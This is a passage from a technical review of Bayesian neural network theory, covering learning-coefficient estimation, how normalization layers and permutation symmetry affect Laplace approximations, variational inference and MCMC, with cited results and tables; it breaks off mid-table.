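*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) uses a toy loss of the same form, u²v². It treats the localization radius as the scale for examining the loss and recommends computing the estimate at several radii. Running a longer chain shows only whether the estimate is stable at the chosen radius.

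Deep linear networks are the main test, because exact values of ℓ are known for them. Lau and colleagues obtained accurate estimates for networks of up to 100 million weights, with γ = 1 and separate sampler settings for each size. *From Global to Local* (2025) also benchmarks samplers on deep linear networks, and those that adapt the step size to each weight did best. Exact values are not known for image classifiers or language models, so Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates only between similar networks. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the estimator with a localizing Gaussian targets the true local coefficient under suitable conditions on γ.

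Ji and colleagues found that these conditions can be impossible to meet in a large model. They ran the sampler on Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, using a bracket-matching task. They sampled five components and the whole model at four stages of training. With γ = 100, the usual tempering and the smaller of two step sizes, the sampler moved the weights by about three times their typical magnitude. No chain ended in the region where the model's predictions stayed roughly the same. The estimates were negative in 21 to 24 of the 24 cases, although a learning coefficient cannot be negative. The sampler had in effect continued to train the model and found weights with lower loss than the starting point.

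Holding the chains in place required a γ of about 700,000, which made the loss gradient negligible, so the draws came from the localizing Gaussian alone. Ji and colleagues therefore set the allowed region explicitly and sampled one component at a time. At the final checkpoint, their estimates had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the trace of the Fisher information matrix, which for this loss is an average Gauss–Newton matrix. The estimates at this scale thus mostly measured ordinary curvature. Effects beyond curvature appeared at larger radii, but at those radii the draws for the model's larger components left the region where predictions were preserved.

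### From the posterior to gradient descent

Watanabe's results are about a distribution over weights, but training produces a single weight vector, and this difference affects even the leading term of the prediction error. Murfet and colleagues recall that averaging predictions over the exact posterior gives an expected error of ℓ/n, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution. A MAP solution has an error of C/n, where C is generally larger than ℓ in a singular model. Whether estimates of ℓ predict the test error of trained networks is an empirical question.

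One can try to close the gap by treating training as a sampler. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) sets out the usual argument that, with small steps and small batches, stochastic gradient descent approximates Langevin dynamics, whose long-run distribution is a tempered posterior. The approximation requires gradient noise of equal strength in every direction. In practice, the noise depends on the weights and vanishes along any direction that changes no output, so to first order it does not move the weights along a symmetry orbit.

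The loss surface also differs. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) notes that the Bayesian theory describes how the posterior concentrates on the most singular minima, while training searches locally on the loss of one fixed dataset. For β = 0, gradient descent without weight decay or noise preserves a² − b². Starting from a = 2 and b = 0.1, it stops at a ≈ 2 and b = 0, far from the centre of the cross.

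In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026) relate stochastic gradient descent to the Bayesian posterior without assuming quadratic minima. They model the late phase of training as diffusion through a porous medium, in which the local learning coefficient determines how much room the weights have to move. Standard diffusion spreads in proportion to the square root of time, but the weights in their experiments spread more slowly. Where the coefficient is roughly constant, the long-run density of the weights is proportional to exp(−L(w)/D), where D is an effective diffusion coefficient. Since the likelihood is exp(−nL(w)), this density is proportional to the likelihood raised to the power 1/(nD). Raising the density to the power nD and multiplying by the prior gives the Bayesian posterior, up to a normalizing constant.

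To test this, Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained many identical networks on the two-moons dataset, an artificial classification task with two interlocking crescents of points. They grouped the solutions into clusters and compared how often training and a Langevin sampler ended in each. Training ended in one cluster more often than the sampler did, but after the tempering correction the two distributions almost coincided, with a divergence of 0.009. They chose the correction's length scale by comparing the predicted and observed distributions of training solutions at several values, so part of the agreement may come from fitting. The reference posterior was also approximate, and the comparison does not test the shape of the distribution within each cluster.

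The derivation assumes large batches and a local steady state, and it does not cover Adam. The steady state is doubtful for large image models. In this theory, displacement grows as a power of training time. The fitted exponent for a ResNet18 is 0.004, so training a thousand times longer would move the weights only about 3% farther. For three small language models, the exponents are between 0.32 and 0.49, so the same increase would move the weights roughly 10 to 30 times as far. Even if the image classifier's long-run distribution were a tempered posterior, no realistic training run would come close to sampling it.

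## Normalization layers and the missing minimum

Every ReLU rescaling orbit has one point of smallest norm, and weight decay selects it. The orbits produced by normalization layers have no such point, because each is a ray along which the norm can shrink towards zero but never reach it. The regularized loss of a normalized network therefore has no minimum on which to centre a Gaussian.

### Which weights have a free length

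Like batch normalization, layer and group normalization subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation, but they compute these statistics separately for each example instead of across a batch. Layer normalization uses all the units in a layer, and group normalization uses a subset of them. In each case, multiplying all the weights that feed a set of values normalized together by k > 0 leaves the normalized values unchanged.

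Antorán and colleagues illustrate layer normalization with one input and two hidden units. With incoming weights of 1 and 2 and an input of 3, the units receive 3 and 6, which have mean 4.5 and standard deviation 1.5, so the normalized values are −1 and 1. Weights of 10 and 20 give the same values, but weights of 10 and 2 give 1 and −1. Multiplying all the layer's weights by the same positive number therefore leaves the normalized values unchanged, but rescaling one unit's weights alone can change them. Under batch normalization, each unit's weights can be rescaled separately without changing the normalized values. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023) note this difference in *Rotational Equilibrium*.

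The position of the normalization also matters. In a pre-activation ResNet, batch normalization comes before each weight layer, and every block adds its output to a running sum. Multiplying one block's weights by k changes that block's share of the sum. The function stays the same only if all weights before the output layer are multiplied by the same factor, so they form a single group.

Implementations add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, so the invariance fails for extremely small weights. The results below assume a layer without that constant.

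### Why the regularized loss has no minimum

Let v be a group of d weights with a free length, and let u be all the other weights. Since f(u, kv) = f(u, v) for every k > 0,

V(u, kv) = nL(u, v) + (λ/2)(‖u‖² + k²‖v‖²) + constant.

Only the term with k² depends on k. From any point where v is not zero, an arbitrarily small reduction in k lowers V, so that point is not a local minimum. At v = 0 the normalized values would be 0/0, so the function is undefined there. V therefore has no local minimum. Antorán and colleagues state this as a proposition, and the proof works for any diagonal prior precision matrix.

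At k = 1 the slope of V with respect to k is λ‖v‖², so V has no stationary point either. Balancing the weights removes the slope along ReLU rescaling orbits, but it cannot remove this slope, which is positive everywhere on the ray. The Gauss–Newton version of the Laplace approximation still produces a Gaussian wherever training stops, so computing it does not reveal that the stationary point is missing.

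### The exact posterior is a thin shell

The posterior itself is well defined. In classification the likelihood never exceeds 1, so its product with the prior has a finite integral. Write v = rθ, where r is the length of v and θ is a unit vector. The volume element is r^(d−1) dr dθ, so in these coordinates the posterior density is proportional to

exp(−nL(u, θ) − (λ/2)‖u‖²) · r^(d−1) exp(−λr²/2).

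The length appears only in the second factor, which does not depend on the data. The length is therefore independent of the direction and of all other weights, and it keeps its prior distribution, in which λr² follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. This distribution has mean d, so for large d the length is close to √(d/λ), with a standard deviation of about 1/√(2λ).

For example, a 3 × 3 convolutional filter with 64 input channels has 576 weights. With λ = 25, the length of its weight vector under the posterior is 4.8 ± 0.14. The posterior density is about 10¹²⁵ times higher near the origin than at length 4.8 in the same direction, but the volume there is so small that it holds almost no probability. In polar coordinates, the density of the length r has an ordinary peak at √((d − 1)/λ). The missing minimum is therefore a property of the density in the usual weight coordinates,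 and we can infer little from it about where the probability lies.

The prior over directions is uniform for every value of the prior precision λ, so for a normalized group λ affects neither the exact posterior's predictions nor the exact evidence. Only the distribution of the direction needs an approximation.

### How training sets the length

Trained weights do not shrink to zero, because gradient steps lengthen them. Moving along v leaves the data loss unchanged, so the gradient is perpendicular to v, and by Pythagoras a perpendicular step makes v longer. Let s² be the average squared norm of the group's gradient at unit length. At length r it is s²/r², because the same step turns a longer vector by a smaller angle. One step of stochastic gradient descent with learning rate η changes r² by about

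η²s²/r² − 2ημr².

The two terms cancel at r⁴ = ηs²/(2μ), so the length settles at a value proportional to (η/μ)^(1/4). Antorán and colleagues describe the length as inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay. The length does shrink as weight decay gets stronger, but more slowly than inverse proportionality implies.

Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025) tested this fourth-root law in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*. They modified a narrow ResNet-18 with 43,692 weights so that its whole output was scale-invariant, and trained it on CIFAR-10 for a million steps at many combinations of η and μ. The final weight lengths followed the law closely except when η and μ were both large, because the law includes only gradient noise, and at large values the average gradient also lengthens the weights noticeably.

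The trained length and the posterior's typical length depend differently on μ and the learning rate η. If s² stays the same, raising μ by a factor of 16 divides the posterior's typical length by four but the trained length by only two. Raising η by a factor of 16 doubles the trained length but does not change the posterior.

The length at which the weights settle depends on the optimizer. For AdamW, Kosson and colleagues derive √(ηd/(2μ)), where μ is the decoupled decay coefficient. This length doesn't depend on the size of the gradients because AdamW divides by it. With μ = 0.01, the 576-weight filter settles at length 5.4 for η = 0.001 and 1.7 for η = 0.0001 on any dataset.

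Ordinary training runs may not reach these values, because the learning rate usually falls during training. The formula for a single step implies that the gap between r⁴ and its final value shrinks by a factor of e every 1/(4ημ) steps. With η = 0.1, μ = 0.0005, no momentum and batches of 128 from 50,000 images, that takes about 13 epochs. After η is cut to 0.001, it takes about 1,300 epochs. The length at the end of training then depends mostly on the learning rate used earlier.

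The length in turn controls how fast the direction changes. Van Laarhoven (2017) argued in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* that weight decay therefore acts on normalized weights through the effective learning rate and has no regularizing effect of its own. Sadrtdinov and colleagues derive the resulting distribution of directions. If gradient noise is equally strong in all directions, the long-run density of θ is proportional to exp(−L(θ)/T), where the temperature T grows with the product ημ. The exact posterior density is instead proportional to exp(−nL(θ)) and does not depend on μ. In real networks the noise is uneven, so an unknown function replaces L in the long-run density.

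### Error bars that depend on the length

A Gaussian centred on the trained weights inherits their accidental length. The consequences are easiest to follow for linearized Laplace, which predicts with the network's first-order expansion around the trained weights and usually does better than running the network on sampled weights. By scale invariance,

f(u, kv + δ) = f(u, v + δ/k),

so a small step δ has 1/k times the effect once the weights are k times as long. The part of the Jacobian that belongs to v, which contains the derivatives of the outputs, therefore scales as 1/k. The corresponding block of the Gauss–Newton matrix contains products of two derivatives and scales as 1/k².

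Take one direction within the group, perpendicular to v, and ignore its correlations with the others. At k = 1, let j be the derivative of a test prediction along it and h the curvature from the data. The direction contributes the variance

(j/k)² / (h/k² + λ) = j² / (h + k²λ).

Multiplying the weights by k thus has the same effect as multiplying the group's prior precision by k². With j = 1 and λ = 25, the standard deviations are:

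| Scale k of the weights | Direction with h = 75 | Direction with h = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.115 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

All three rows describe the same function. The error bars differ most in directions that the training data do not constrain, and those directions matter most for unfamiliar inputs.

The appropriate length is r = √(d/λ), the typical length under the exact posterior. At this length, the angular variance that the Gaussian gives an unconstrained direction, 1/(λr²), equals 1/d, the variance of each coordinate of a uniformly random unit vector. The Gaussian allows too much variation in direction at shorter lengths and too little at longer ones.

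### Two repairs

Antorán and colleagues recommend two changes. One is to refit the linearized model. Let w_tr be the trained weights, J(x) the Jacobian there, and

h(w, x) = f(w_tr, x) + J(x)(w − w_tr)

the expansion. The standard losses are convex in the outputs, and h is linear in w, so the regularized loss of h has exactly one minimum, w_lin, even though the network's own regularized loss has none. The method keeps the Jacobian and the curvature computed at w_tr. It then alternates between finding w_lin for the current prior precisions and choosing the precisions that maximize the evidence of the linear model. The network's output remains the mean prediction, so only the error bars change.

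The refit matters because the evidence formula contains the squared norm of the weights. For a single precision, setting the derivative of the log evidence to zero gives

λ = p_eff / ‖w‖²,

where p_eff is the effective dimension. Inserting w_tr makes the norm too large. The outputs do not change along v, so the trained vector v contributes nothing to J(x)w_tr, yet its whole length counts in the norm. In w_lin the penalty has removed that component, which leaves the group's part of w_lin perpendicular to v. In a 46,000-weight ResNet trained on the MNIST digits, using w_tr produced precisions roughly a hundred times smaller than using w_lin, and error bars that were far too wide.

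The refit alone does not make the error bars independent of k. For that, Antorán and colleagues recommend a separate prior precision for each normalized group. The proof matches every setting of the original problem with one of the rescaled problem. Suppose the trained weights in the group are k times as long. Multiply the group's part of w by k as well, and divide its prior precision λᵥ by k². Then:

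- The linear predictions stay the same, because the Jacobian's factor 1/k cancels the factor k in the weights.
- The penalty stays the same, because (λᵥ/k²)‖kv‖² = λᵥ‖v‖².
- The determinant term of the evidence stays the same, because curvature and prior precision both scale by 1/k² within the group.

The loss and the evidence therefore take the same values at matching settings, so their optima match too. To see what happens to the error bars, let G be the Gauss–Newton matrix, Λ the diagonal matrix of prior precisions, and D the diagonal matrix with k for weights in the group and 1 for all others. Rescaling turns J into JD⁻¹ and G + Λ into D⁻¹(G + Λ)D⁻¹. The predictive variance becomes

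JD⁻¹ [D⁻¹(G + Λ)D⁻¹]⁻¹ D⁻¹Jᵀ = J(G + Λ)⁻¹Jᵀ,

which does not contain k. A shared precision breaks the argument, because it cannot fall by k² for one group and stay fixed for the output layer.

The guarantee applies to precisions chosen by maximizing the evidence. If a user sets them by hand and leaves them unchanged when k changes, the dependence on k returns. The network's exact evidence does not depend on λᵥ, so the best λᵥ is a setting of the linear model rather than a belief about the network's weights.

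### How much the repairs improve the error bars

Antorán and colleagues tested both changes on networks small enough to compute the full Gauss–Newton matrix, mostly with about 46,000 weights. The transformer had two encoder layers with two attention heads each, used layer normalization in alternating layers, and classified digits presented as variable-length sets of points. The convolutional network and the two ResNets used batch normalization on MNIST. A U-Net, an image-to-image network with group normalization, reconstructed written characters from simulated tomographic scans. For a ResNet-50 with 23 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10, they had to use the KFAC approximation instead of the full matrix.

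The measure is the negative log-likelihood on test data (lower is better). The mean predictions are identical within each row, so any difference in score comes from the error bars.

| Network | Trained weights, one precision | Trained weights, separate precisions | Refit, one precision | Refit, separate precisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.310 | 0.162 | 0.162 | 0.162 |
| Convolutional network | 0.253 | 0.205 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
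| ResNet | 0.252 | 0.236 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| Pre-activation ResNet | 0.220 | 0.239 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| U-Net | −1.164 | −1.703 | −1.793 | −2.240 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.570 | 0.567 | 0.112 | 0.109 |

For the image classifiers, nearly all of the gain comes from the refit. Separate precisions help the U-Net substantially, and for the transformer either change alone is enough. The transformer results are the noisiest, with standard errors of 0.04 to 0.06 over five training runs. A shared precision can do well if the trained weights happen to have a suitable length. In a separate test on a small regression network with layer normalization, rescaling the normalized weights by hand changed the error bars under a shared precision but not under separate ones.

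The size of the gain depends on how well the optimizer solves the linear problem. In a fully normalized network with a linear output layer, h simplifies to J(x)w. Fitting this form gave the ResNet-50 a score of 0.112 with one precision, while fitting the original expansion gave 0.190, although the two are mathematically equivalent. Antorán and colleagues attribute the difference to numerical stability.

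The predictive distributions obtained with w_tr and w_lin moved further apart as training continued, so longer training did not make the refit unnecessary. The same happened in a ResNet that replaced normalization with FixUp, a scheme of careful initialization and trainable multipliers, even though that network's regularized loss does have a minimum.

For batch normalization, the theory calls for a separate precision per unit, but the researchers found no benefit over one per layer. They suggest that units in the same layer end up with incoming weight vectors of similar length. The AdamW formula supports this, since it gives equal lengths for units with the same number of incoming weights, but the convolutional networks here used stochastic gradient descent.

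### Later priors for normalized networks

Separate precisions can fail in another way. In *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace*, Antorán, Padhy and colleagues (2022) fitted one precision per layer to a 29,000-weight convolutional network on MNIST. The procedure had not converged after 15 rounds, even with exact covariances, and the precisions of all layers but the last kept growing. The last layer's activations were enough to predict the labels, so maximizing the evidence pruned away the features from every other layer and removed their contribution to the error bars.

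Their alternative is a diagonal version of the g-prior, a prior from classical regression. It gives weight i the precision a·Gᵢᵢ, where Gᵢᵢ is the weight's diagonal entry in the Gauss–Newton matrix and a is a single number for the whole network. Since Gᵢᵢ scales as 1/k² within a normalized group, so does the precision. Antorán Cabiscol (2024) proves in *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* that the error bars are then independent of k for every value of a, including values that do not maximize the evidence.

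With this prior and a sampling method that avoids storing the covariance matrix, Antorán, Padhy and colleagues reached a test negative log-likelihood of 1.07 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The plain network scored 1.40, KFAC with layerwise precisions 1.12, and an ensemble of five networks 0.90. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 improved only from 0.936 to 0.924 in a single run, and the value of *a* had not fully converged. Both the prior and the covariance approximation differ in these comparisons, so they do not isolate the benefit of the g-prior.

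*Scale-invariant Bayesian Neural Networks with Connectivity Tangent Kernel* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2022) instead places the prior on relative changes to the weights. Each weight is written as its trained value times (1 + cᵢ), and every cᵢ has the same Gaussian prior. The standard deviation of each weight is then proportional to its trained size, so the precision again scales as 1/k². This also covers ReLU rescaling. Pal and Rai state the general condition for that case, which is that prior precision must transform in the same way as curvature.

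Both priors need special treatment for some weights. Under the g-prior, a weight attached to a pixel that is black in every training image has zero curvature, so its prior precision is zero and its variance is infinite. Antorán Cabiscol therefore requires implementations to keep the diagonal entries above zero. Under the relative prior, a weight whose trained value is exactly zero has zero variance and is fixed at zero. Both priors depend on the training data, so neither expresses beliefs held before seeing it.

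Specifying a prior in advance is simpler for normalized weights in one respect, because the prior's scale does not matter. *Priors Matter* (2025) makes this point for deep Q-learning, in which a network learns to estimate the future reward of each action, and adds that the trainable gains and offsets of layer normalization still need their own priors. It also finds that a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, fits trained weights much better, especially with layer normalization. The prior's shape still matters for normalized weights, because an isotropic Gaussian makes all directions of v equally likely, whereas independent Laplace priors favour directions in which a few weights are large and the rest are small.

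## Permutation symmetry and repeated modes

Permutation symmetry gives the regularized loss a huge number of equally good minima, unlike in a normalized network, where the regularized loss has no minimum. Reordering the units of a layer changes neither the network's function nor ‖w‖², so weight decay penalizes every ordering equally, whatever its coefficient.

If a layer has m distinct units, every mode of the posterior has m! copies of equal height and shape. Further hidden layers multiply the count. Giving each unit its own prior precision breaks the symmetry, but small differences between the precisions have little effect. For example, if two units have weights with squared norms 2 and 1 and prior precisions 25 and 25.25, exchanging their weights raises the penalty by 0.125, so the second copy still has 88% of the density of the first.

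### What one Gaussian misses

Suppose the copies lie far apart compared with their widths. The region around each copy is a reordering of the region around any other, so likelihood times prior has the same integral over each. Reordering the units also leaves the network's output unchanged for every input, so averaging predictions over one region gives the same result as averaging over all of them. A Gaussian that describes one region accurately therefore predicts correctly, even though it covers only 1/m! of the probability. Training seems to settle in one copy. Laurent and colleagues tracked the order of the units during training and saw no sign that units exchanged places in the last phase.

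The evidence includes every copy, so it is m! times the integral over one region, and the Laplace estimate of log p(D) is too low by log m!. That is 205 nats (units of the natural logarithm) for 64 units and 496 nats for 128. With tanh units, sign flips add another log 2 per unit, for a total of 585 nats at 128 units. The correction doesn't depend on the prior precision, so it doesn't affect the choice of λ for a fixed architecture. In a comparison of widths, the permutation correction alone favours 128 units over 64 by 291 nats.

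Adding log m! to the Laplace log evidence is wrong when the permuted copies of the mode overlap. If the likelihood doesn't depend on the weights, the posterior equals the prior, a single Gaussian that is unchanged by permuting the units. The Laplace evidence is then already exact, and adding log m! would overestimate the log evidence by 205 nats for m = 64. Identical units, which weight decay can produce, also reduce the number of copies. If k of the m units are identical, only m!/k! orderings are distinct.

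Overlap is more likely in wide layers. *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (Gelberg, van der Ouderaa et al., 2024) proves that in a network with one hidden layer, the distance to the nearest permuted copy shrinks relative to ‖w‖ as the width m grows. The paper's bound falls only as 1/log m, but a short argument gives a faster rate. The two units with the smallest norms have at most 2/m of the total squared norm between them, so exchanging them moves the weights by at most √(8/m)·‖w‖. If the squared norm is 50, this distance is at most 0.63 for 1,000 units and 0.2 for 10,000, and 0.2 is one prior standard deviation when λ = 25.

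These bounds are relative to the norm, but overlap depends on the posterior's width. If ‖w‖² grows in proportion to m, the bound on the distance does not shrink. At the global minimum of the regularized loss, the norm can't keep growing with m, because a wide network can reproduce a narrow one by setting the weights of its extra units to zero. Even then, the copies may not overlap, because the data may confine the weights to much less than a prior standard deviation in the direction that separates them.

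### Variational inference

The Laplace approximation looks only at the neighbourhood of one mode. Variational inference instead chooses a Gaussian q by optimization and evaluates the loss at weights drawn from q, so it can respond to several modes at once. It maximizes

ELBO(q) = E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ prior) = log p(D) − KL(q ‖ posterior),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The name stands for evidence lower bound. The most common choice, called mean-field, gives q a diagonal covariance matrix.

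If q matches one of m! separate copies perfectly, its divergence from the whole posterior is log m!, and the bound is too low by that amount. A constant shortfall would not affect which q is best, but this one depends on q. Gelberg and colleagues compare q with its symmetrized version, the average of q over all permutations. Both give the same predictions. The symmetrized version has a higher bound, and the difference is the mutual information between a draw and the permutation behind it, or how much a draw reveals about which copy it came from. For two copies with equal spherical Gaussians, the difference is:

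| Distance between copies, in standard deviations | Gain from symmetrizing, in nats |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.69 |

The limit is log 2. The ordinary objective leaves this gain out, which in effect penalizes any Gaussian that distinguishes between units. In *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference*, Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues (2022) derive the same quantity for a wider class of symmetries and call it the invariance gap. It is zero when q equals the prior, so the objective favours Gaussians close to the prior. For permutations, it is zero whenever all units have the same distribution. In an earlier workshop paper, *On Symmetries in Variational Bayesian Neural Nets*, Kurle, Januschowski and colleagues accordingly find a bias towards identical weights, such as weights centred on zero, which causes severe underfitting.

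On a small dataset, the invariance gap of a Gaussian that fully separates the units can exceed the largest possible gain in expected log-likelihood over the prior. The best q cannot have such a large gap. Its ELBO is at least as high as the prior's, so its divergence from the prior cannot exceed that gain, and the invariance gap is never larger than the divergence. For example, with 100 regression examples, noise variance 1, labels with mean square 1 and a prior output variance of 1, the largest possible gain is 100 nats. A Gaussian that fully separated 64 units would have a gap of 205 nats, so the best Gaussian must leave some units indistinct.

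The penalty from permutation symmetry matters less with more data, because it does not grow with the number of examples, while the benefit of a useful unit does. The penalty averages about 3.2 nats per unit for 64 units and 3.9 for 128, so permutation symmetry alone should suppress only units that improve the log-likelihood by a few nats at most.

Gelberg and colleagues show the effect on a target made of two equal Gaussians. They fitted a single Gaussian, starting it exactly on one of the two components. When the components were up to about five standard deviations apart, the optimizer moved the fitted Gaussian to the midpoint and widened it. At a separation of five, the best Gaussian at the midpoint has a divergence of 0.48 from the target, while a Gaussian on one component has a divergence of log 2, or 0.69. For a network, the midpoint between two modes can be a poor solution. In their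 smallest example, ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x) has to fit α|x|, and the two modes are (α, −α) and (−α, α). At the midpoint both weights are zero, so the network outputs zero for every input.

Tests on real data show much smaller effects. Gelberg and colleagues trained mean-field networks with one hidden layer on MNIST, with and without the symmetrized objective. Accuracy rose from 88.38% to 88.41% with 5 units and from 95.43% to 95.55% with 30. However, they estimated the mutual information from at most 20 permutations at a time, which limits the estimate to log 20, or 3.0 nats. The full correction for 30 units can reach 75 nats, so the experiment tested only a small part of it.

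Kurle and colleagues work out one example completely, a linear model that predicts the average of K weights. Changing the weights without changing their sum does not affect the likelihood, which is a different symmetry from permutation. If the prior variance of the prediction is 1 for every K, the noise variance is 1 and there are ten observations, the exact posterior variance of the prediction is 0.09 for every K. The best mean-field Gaussian gives 1/(1 + 10/K), which is 0.5 for K = 10 and 0.91 for K = 100.

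The paper calls this a collapse to the prior. Maximizing the bound directly shows that only the variances collapse, and that the optimal mean equals the exact posterior mean for every K. The exact posterior here is a single Gaussian, which a full covariance matrix would reproduce, so this failure comes from ignoring correlations rather than from repeated modes. Kurle and colleagues also cite a proof by Coker and colleagues that mean-field networks with odd activation functions do revert to the prior as their width grows, under further conditions. For permutations, Kurle and colleagues check that the gap formula applies but run no experiments, so it is still unclear how much permutations contribute to underfitting in practice.

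### Aligning separately trained posteriors

If permutations account for most of the apparent difference between two fitted posteriors, reordering the units of one should bring it close to the other. Rossi, Singh and Hannagan (2023), in *On permutation symmetries in Bayesian neural network posteriors*, tested this with pairs of mean-field Gaussians trained from different random starts.

The algorithm measures the mismatch between two distributions by the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far probability has to move to turn one into the other. For Gaussians with independent weights, the squared distance is the sum of squared differences between the means and between the standard deviations. Finding the best permutations for all layers jointly is NP-hard, but with all other layers held fixed, finding the best permutation for one layer is a standard assignment problem that computers solve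 quickly. The algorithm therefore improves one layer at a time until the permutations stop changing.

Next, the researchers moved the means and standard deviations in a straight line from one Gaussian to the other and computed the predictive likelihood at 25 points along this path. The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on the path exceeds a straight line between the losses at its ends. Performance dropped sharply between the solutions when the units were not aligned. After alignment, the researchers saw no noticeable barrier for three-layer fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and a nearly zero barrier for a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10. Wider networks had lower barriers after alignment, and the prior variance made no measurable difference.

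Rossi and colleagues conjecture that variational solutions are generally connected in this way. Their results support the view that many apparently separate solutions lie in one region of weight space, up to reordering. The results do not show that this region is Gaussian, since a low-loss line between two points is weak evidence of the region's shape in other directions. Two connected solutions can also make different predictions.

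### Networks without permutation symmetry

One can also remove the symmetry from the architecture and test whether Bayesian training improves. In *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024) fixed a few randomly chosen incoming weights of each unit at random constants, with a different pattern for every unit. Swapping two units would then require changing fixed weights. The constants have to be much larger than typical trained weights, or the symmetry still holds approximately.

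They then fitted Gaussians with a diagonal plus low-rank covariance by variational inference, ten times per network. The results after 50 epochs were:

| Network | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, asymmetric | Calibration error, standard | Calibration error, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-layer fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 56.4% | 57.1% | 0.039 | 0.042 |
| 16-layer fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 13.5% | 55.2% | 0.026 | 0.045 |
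| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 82.0% | 81.9% | 0.045 | 0.044 |
| ResNet110, CIFAR-10 | 75.7% | 77.4% | 0.052 | 0.049 |
| ResNet20 with batch normalization, CIFAR-100 | 56.8% | 58.4% | 0.078 | 0.076 |
| ResNet20 with layer normalization, CIFAR-100 | 50.0% | 51.2% | 0.090 | 0.086 |

Except in the 16-layer network, accuracy changed by less than two percentage points and calibration error barely changed. The gain for ResNet110 is smaller than the spread between runs. The standard 16-layer network did not train at all, and its calibration error is low only because its accuracy and confidence were both near chance. The 8-layer network also has permutation symmetry in every hidden layer but trained normally, so symmetry alone is unlikely to explain the failure. Large fixed weights also change how signals and gradients pass through a deep network, which may be why the 16-layer network trained with them.

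A control would have to fix weights without breaking the symmetry. *Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Rochussen, 2024) comes closer to this. It gave each unit a unique pattern of fixed weights, in a light version with few fixed weights and a heavy version with many. It compared each version with fixing the same number of weights at random. The networks had two hidden layers of 50 units and predicted the energy efficiency of buildings, using mean-field inference.

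The test error was 0.115 for the ordinary network, 0.076 for the heavy structured scheme and 0.096 for its random counterpart. Rochussen attributes the difference to symmetry breaking, but fixing many weights at random also gives almost every unit a unique pattern, as in the networks of Lim and colleagues, so the random control lacks the symmetry too. Fixing the structured weights at zero also removes the symmetry, yet it gave errors of 0.107 in the heavy version and 0.119 in the light one, which is slightly worse than the ordinary network. Rochussen's explanation is that a fixed zero is hard to distinguish from a free weight near zero, so approximate symmetries survive. The nonzero constants, which he optimized together with q, may also help for other reasons.

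### Sampling without visiting every copy

Markov chain Monte Carlo draws samples by moving through weight space step by step, and in principle it reaches every mode. In practice it only has to reach every functionally different mode, not every equivalent copy. Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues (2023) prove in *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* that the predictive distribution depends only on a reference set containing one representative of each group of equivalent weights. The sampler can therefore run in the full space, because it does not matter which copy a sample comes from. This matters because a single layer of 128 tanh units has, by their count, 1.31 × 10²⁵⁴ equivalent settings, which is too many to visit.

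They therefore recommend many short, independent chains and derive a bound on how many are enough. For three functionally different modes that a chain reaches with probabilities 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, the bound gives 1,274 chains as enough to find all three with about 99% probability. This bound is loose, since the chance that all of r chains miss the rarest mode is 0.92^r, which falls below 1% at 56 chains. The harder problem is that nobody knows the number of modes or their probabilities in advance.

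Wiese and colleagues compared one sample from each of 1,274 chains with 1,274 samples from a single chain. They used nine small regression datasets and two tanh networks, one with three hidden units and one with three layers of 16 units. On airfoil noise with the larger network, the mean log predictive density (higher is better) was 0.92 for many chains and 0.72 for one. On yacht resistance it was 3.31 for many chains and 0.15 for one, but on building energy the single chain did better, with 2.07 for many chains and 2.38 for one. In several other cases the two methods tied. Each chain had its own 1,024 warm-up steps, so the many-chain method used far more computation.

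The comparison with ensembles of ten networks is less informative. For the larger network, the ensemble scored between −2.20 and −1.99 on all nine datasets. Such uniformly poor scores suggest a problem with training or the noise estimate rather than missing modes specifically.

After sampling, the researchers mapped equivalent weights of the small network onto each other. On one artificial dataset, this left a single mode, which a Laplace approximation could in principle capture. On another, three modes remained, each representing a different curve through the data. A Gaussian centred on one of those three would give the wrong error bars, no matter how well it fitted that mode.

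### Permuted copies or different functions

Laurent and colleagues compared single-mode and multi-mode approximations on larger networks. For each task, they trained 1,000 networks independently as a reference for the posterior and compared them with 100 samples from each approximate method. They used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which maps both sets of weights into a feature space and measures the distance between their averages there, so it is zero for identical distributions. They computed it layer by layer, once with the original weights and once after sorting and rescaling the units to remove symmetries.

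Each single-mode method also had a version that combined ten independently trained networks. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, with the discrepancies in rescaled units, the results include:

| Method | MMD | MMD, symmetries removed | Accuracy | Calibration error | Detection of unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, one network | 5.7 | 7.0 | 70.7% | 0.014 | 84.5% |
| Laplace, ten networks | 0.6 | 4.3 | 75.2% | 0.078 | 95.1% |
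| Mean-field variational, one network | 9.0 | 10.2 | 57.6% | 0.218 | 81.7% |
| Mean-field variational, ten networks | 6.1 | 5.6 | 66.3% | 0.013 | 91.0% |
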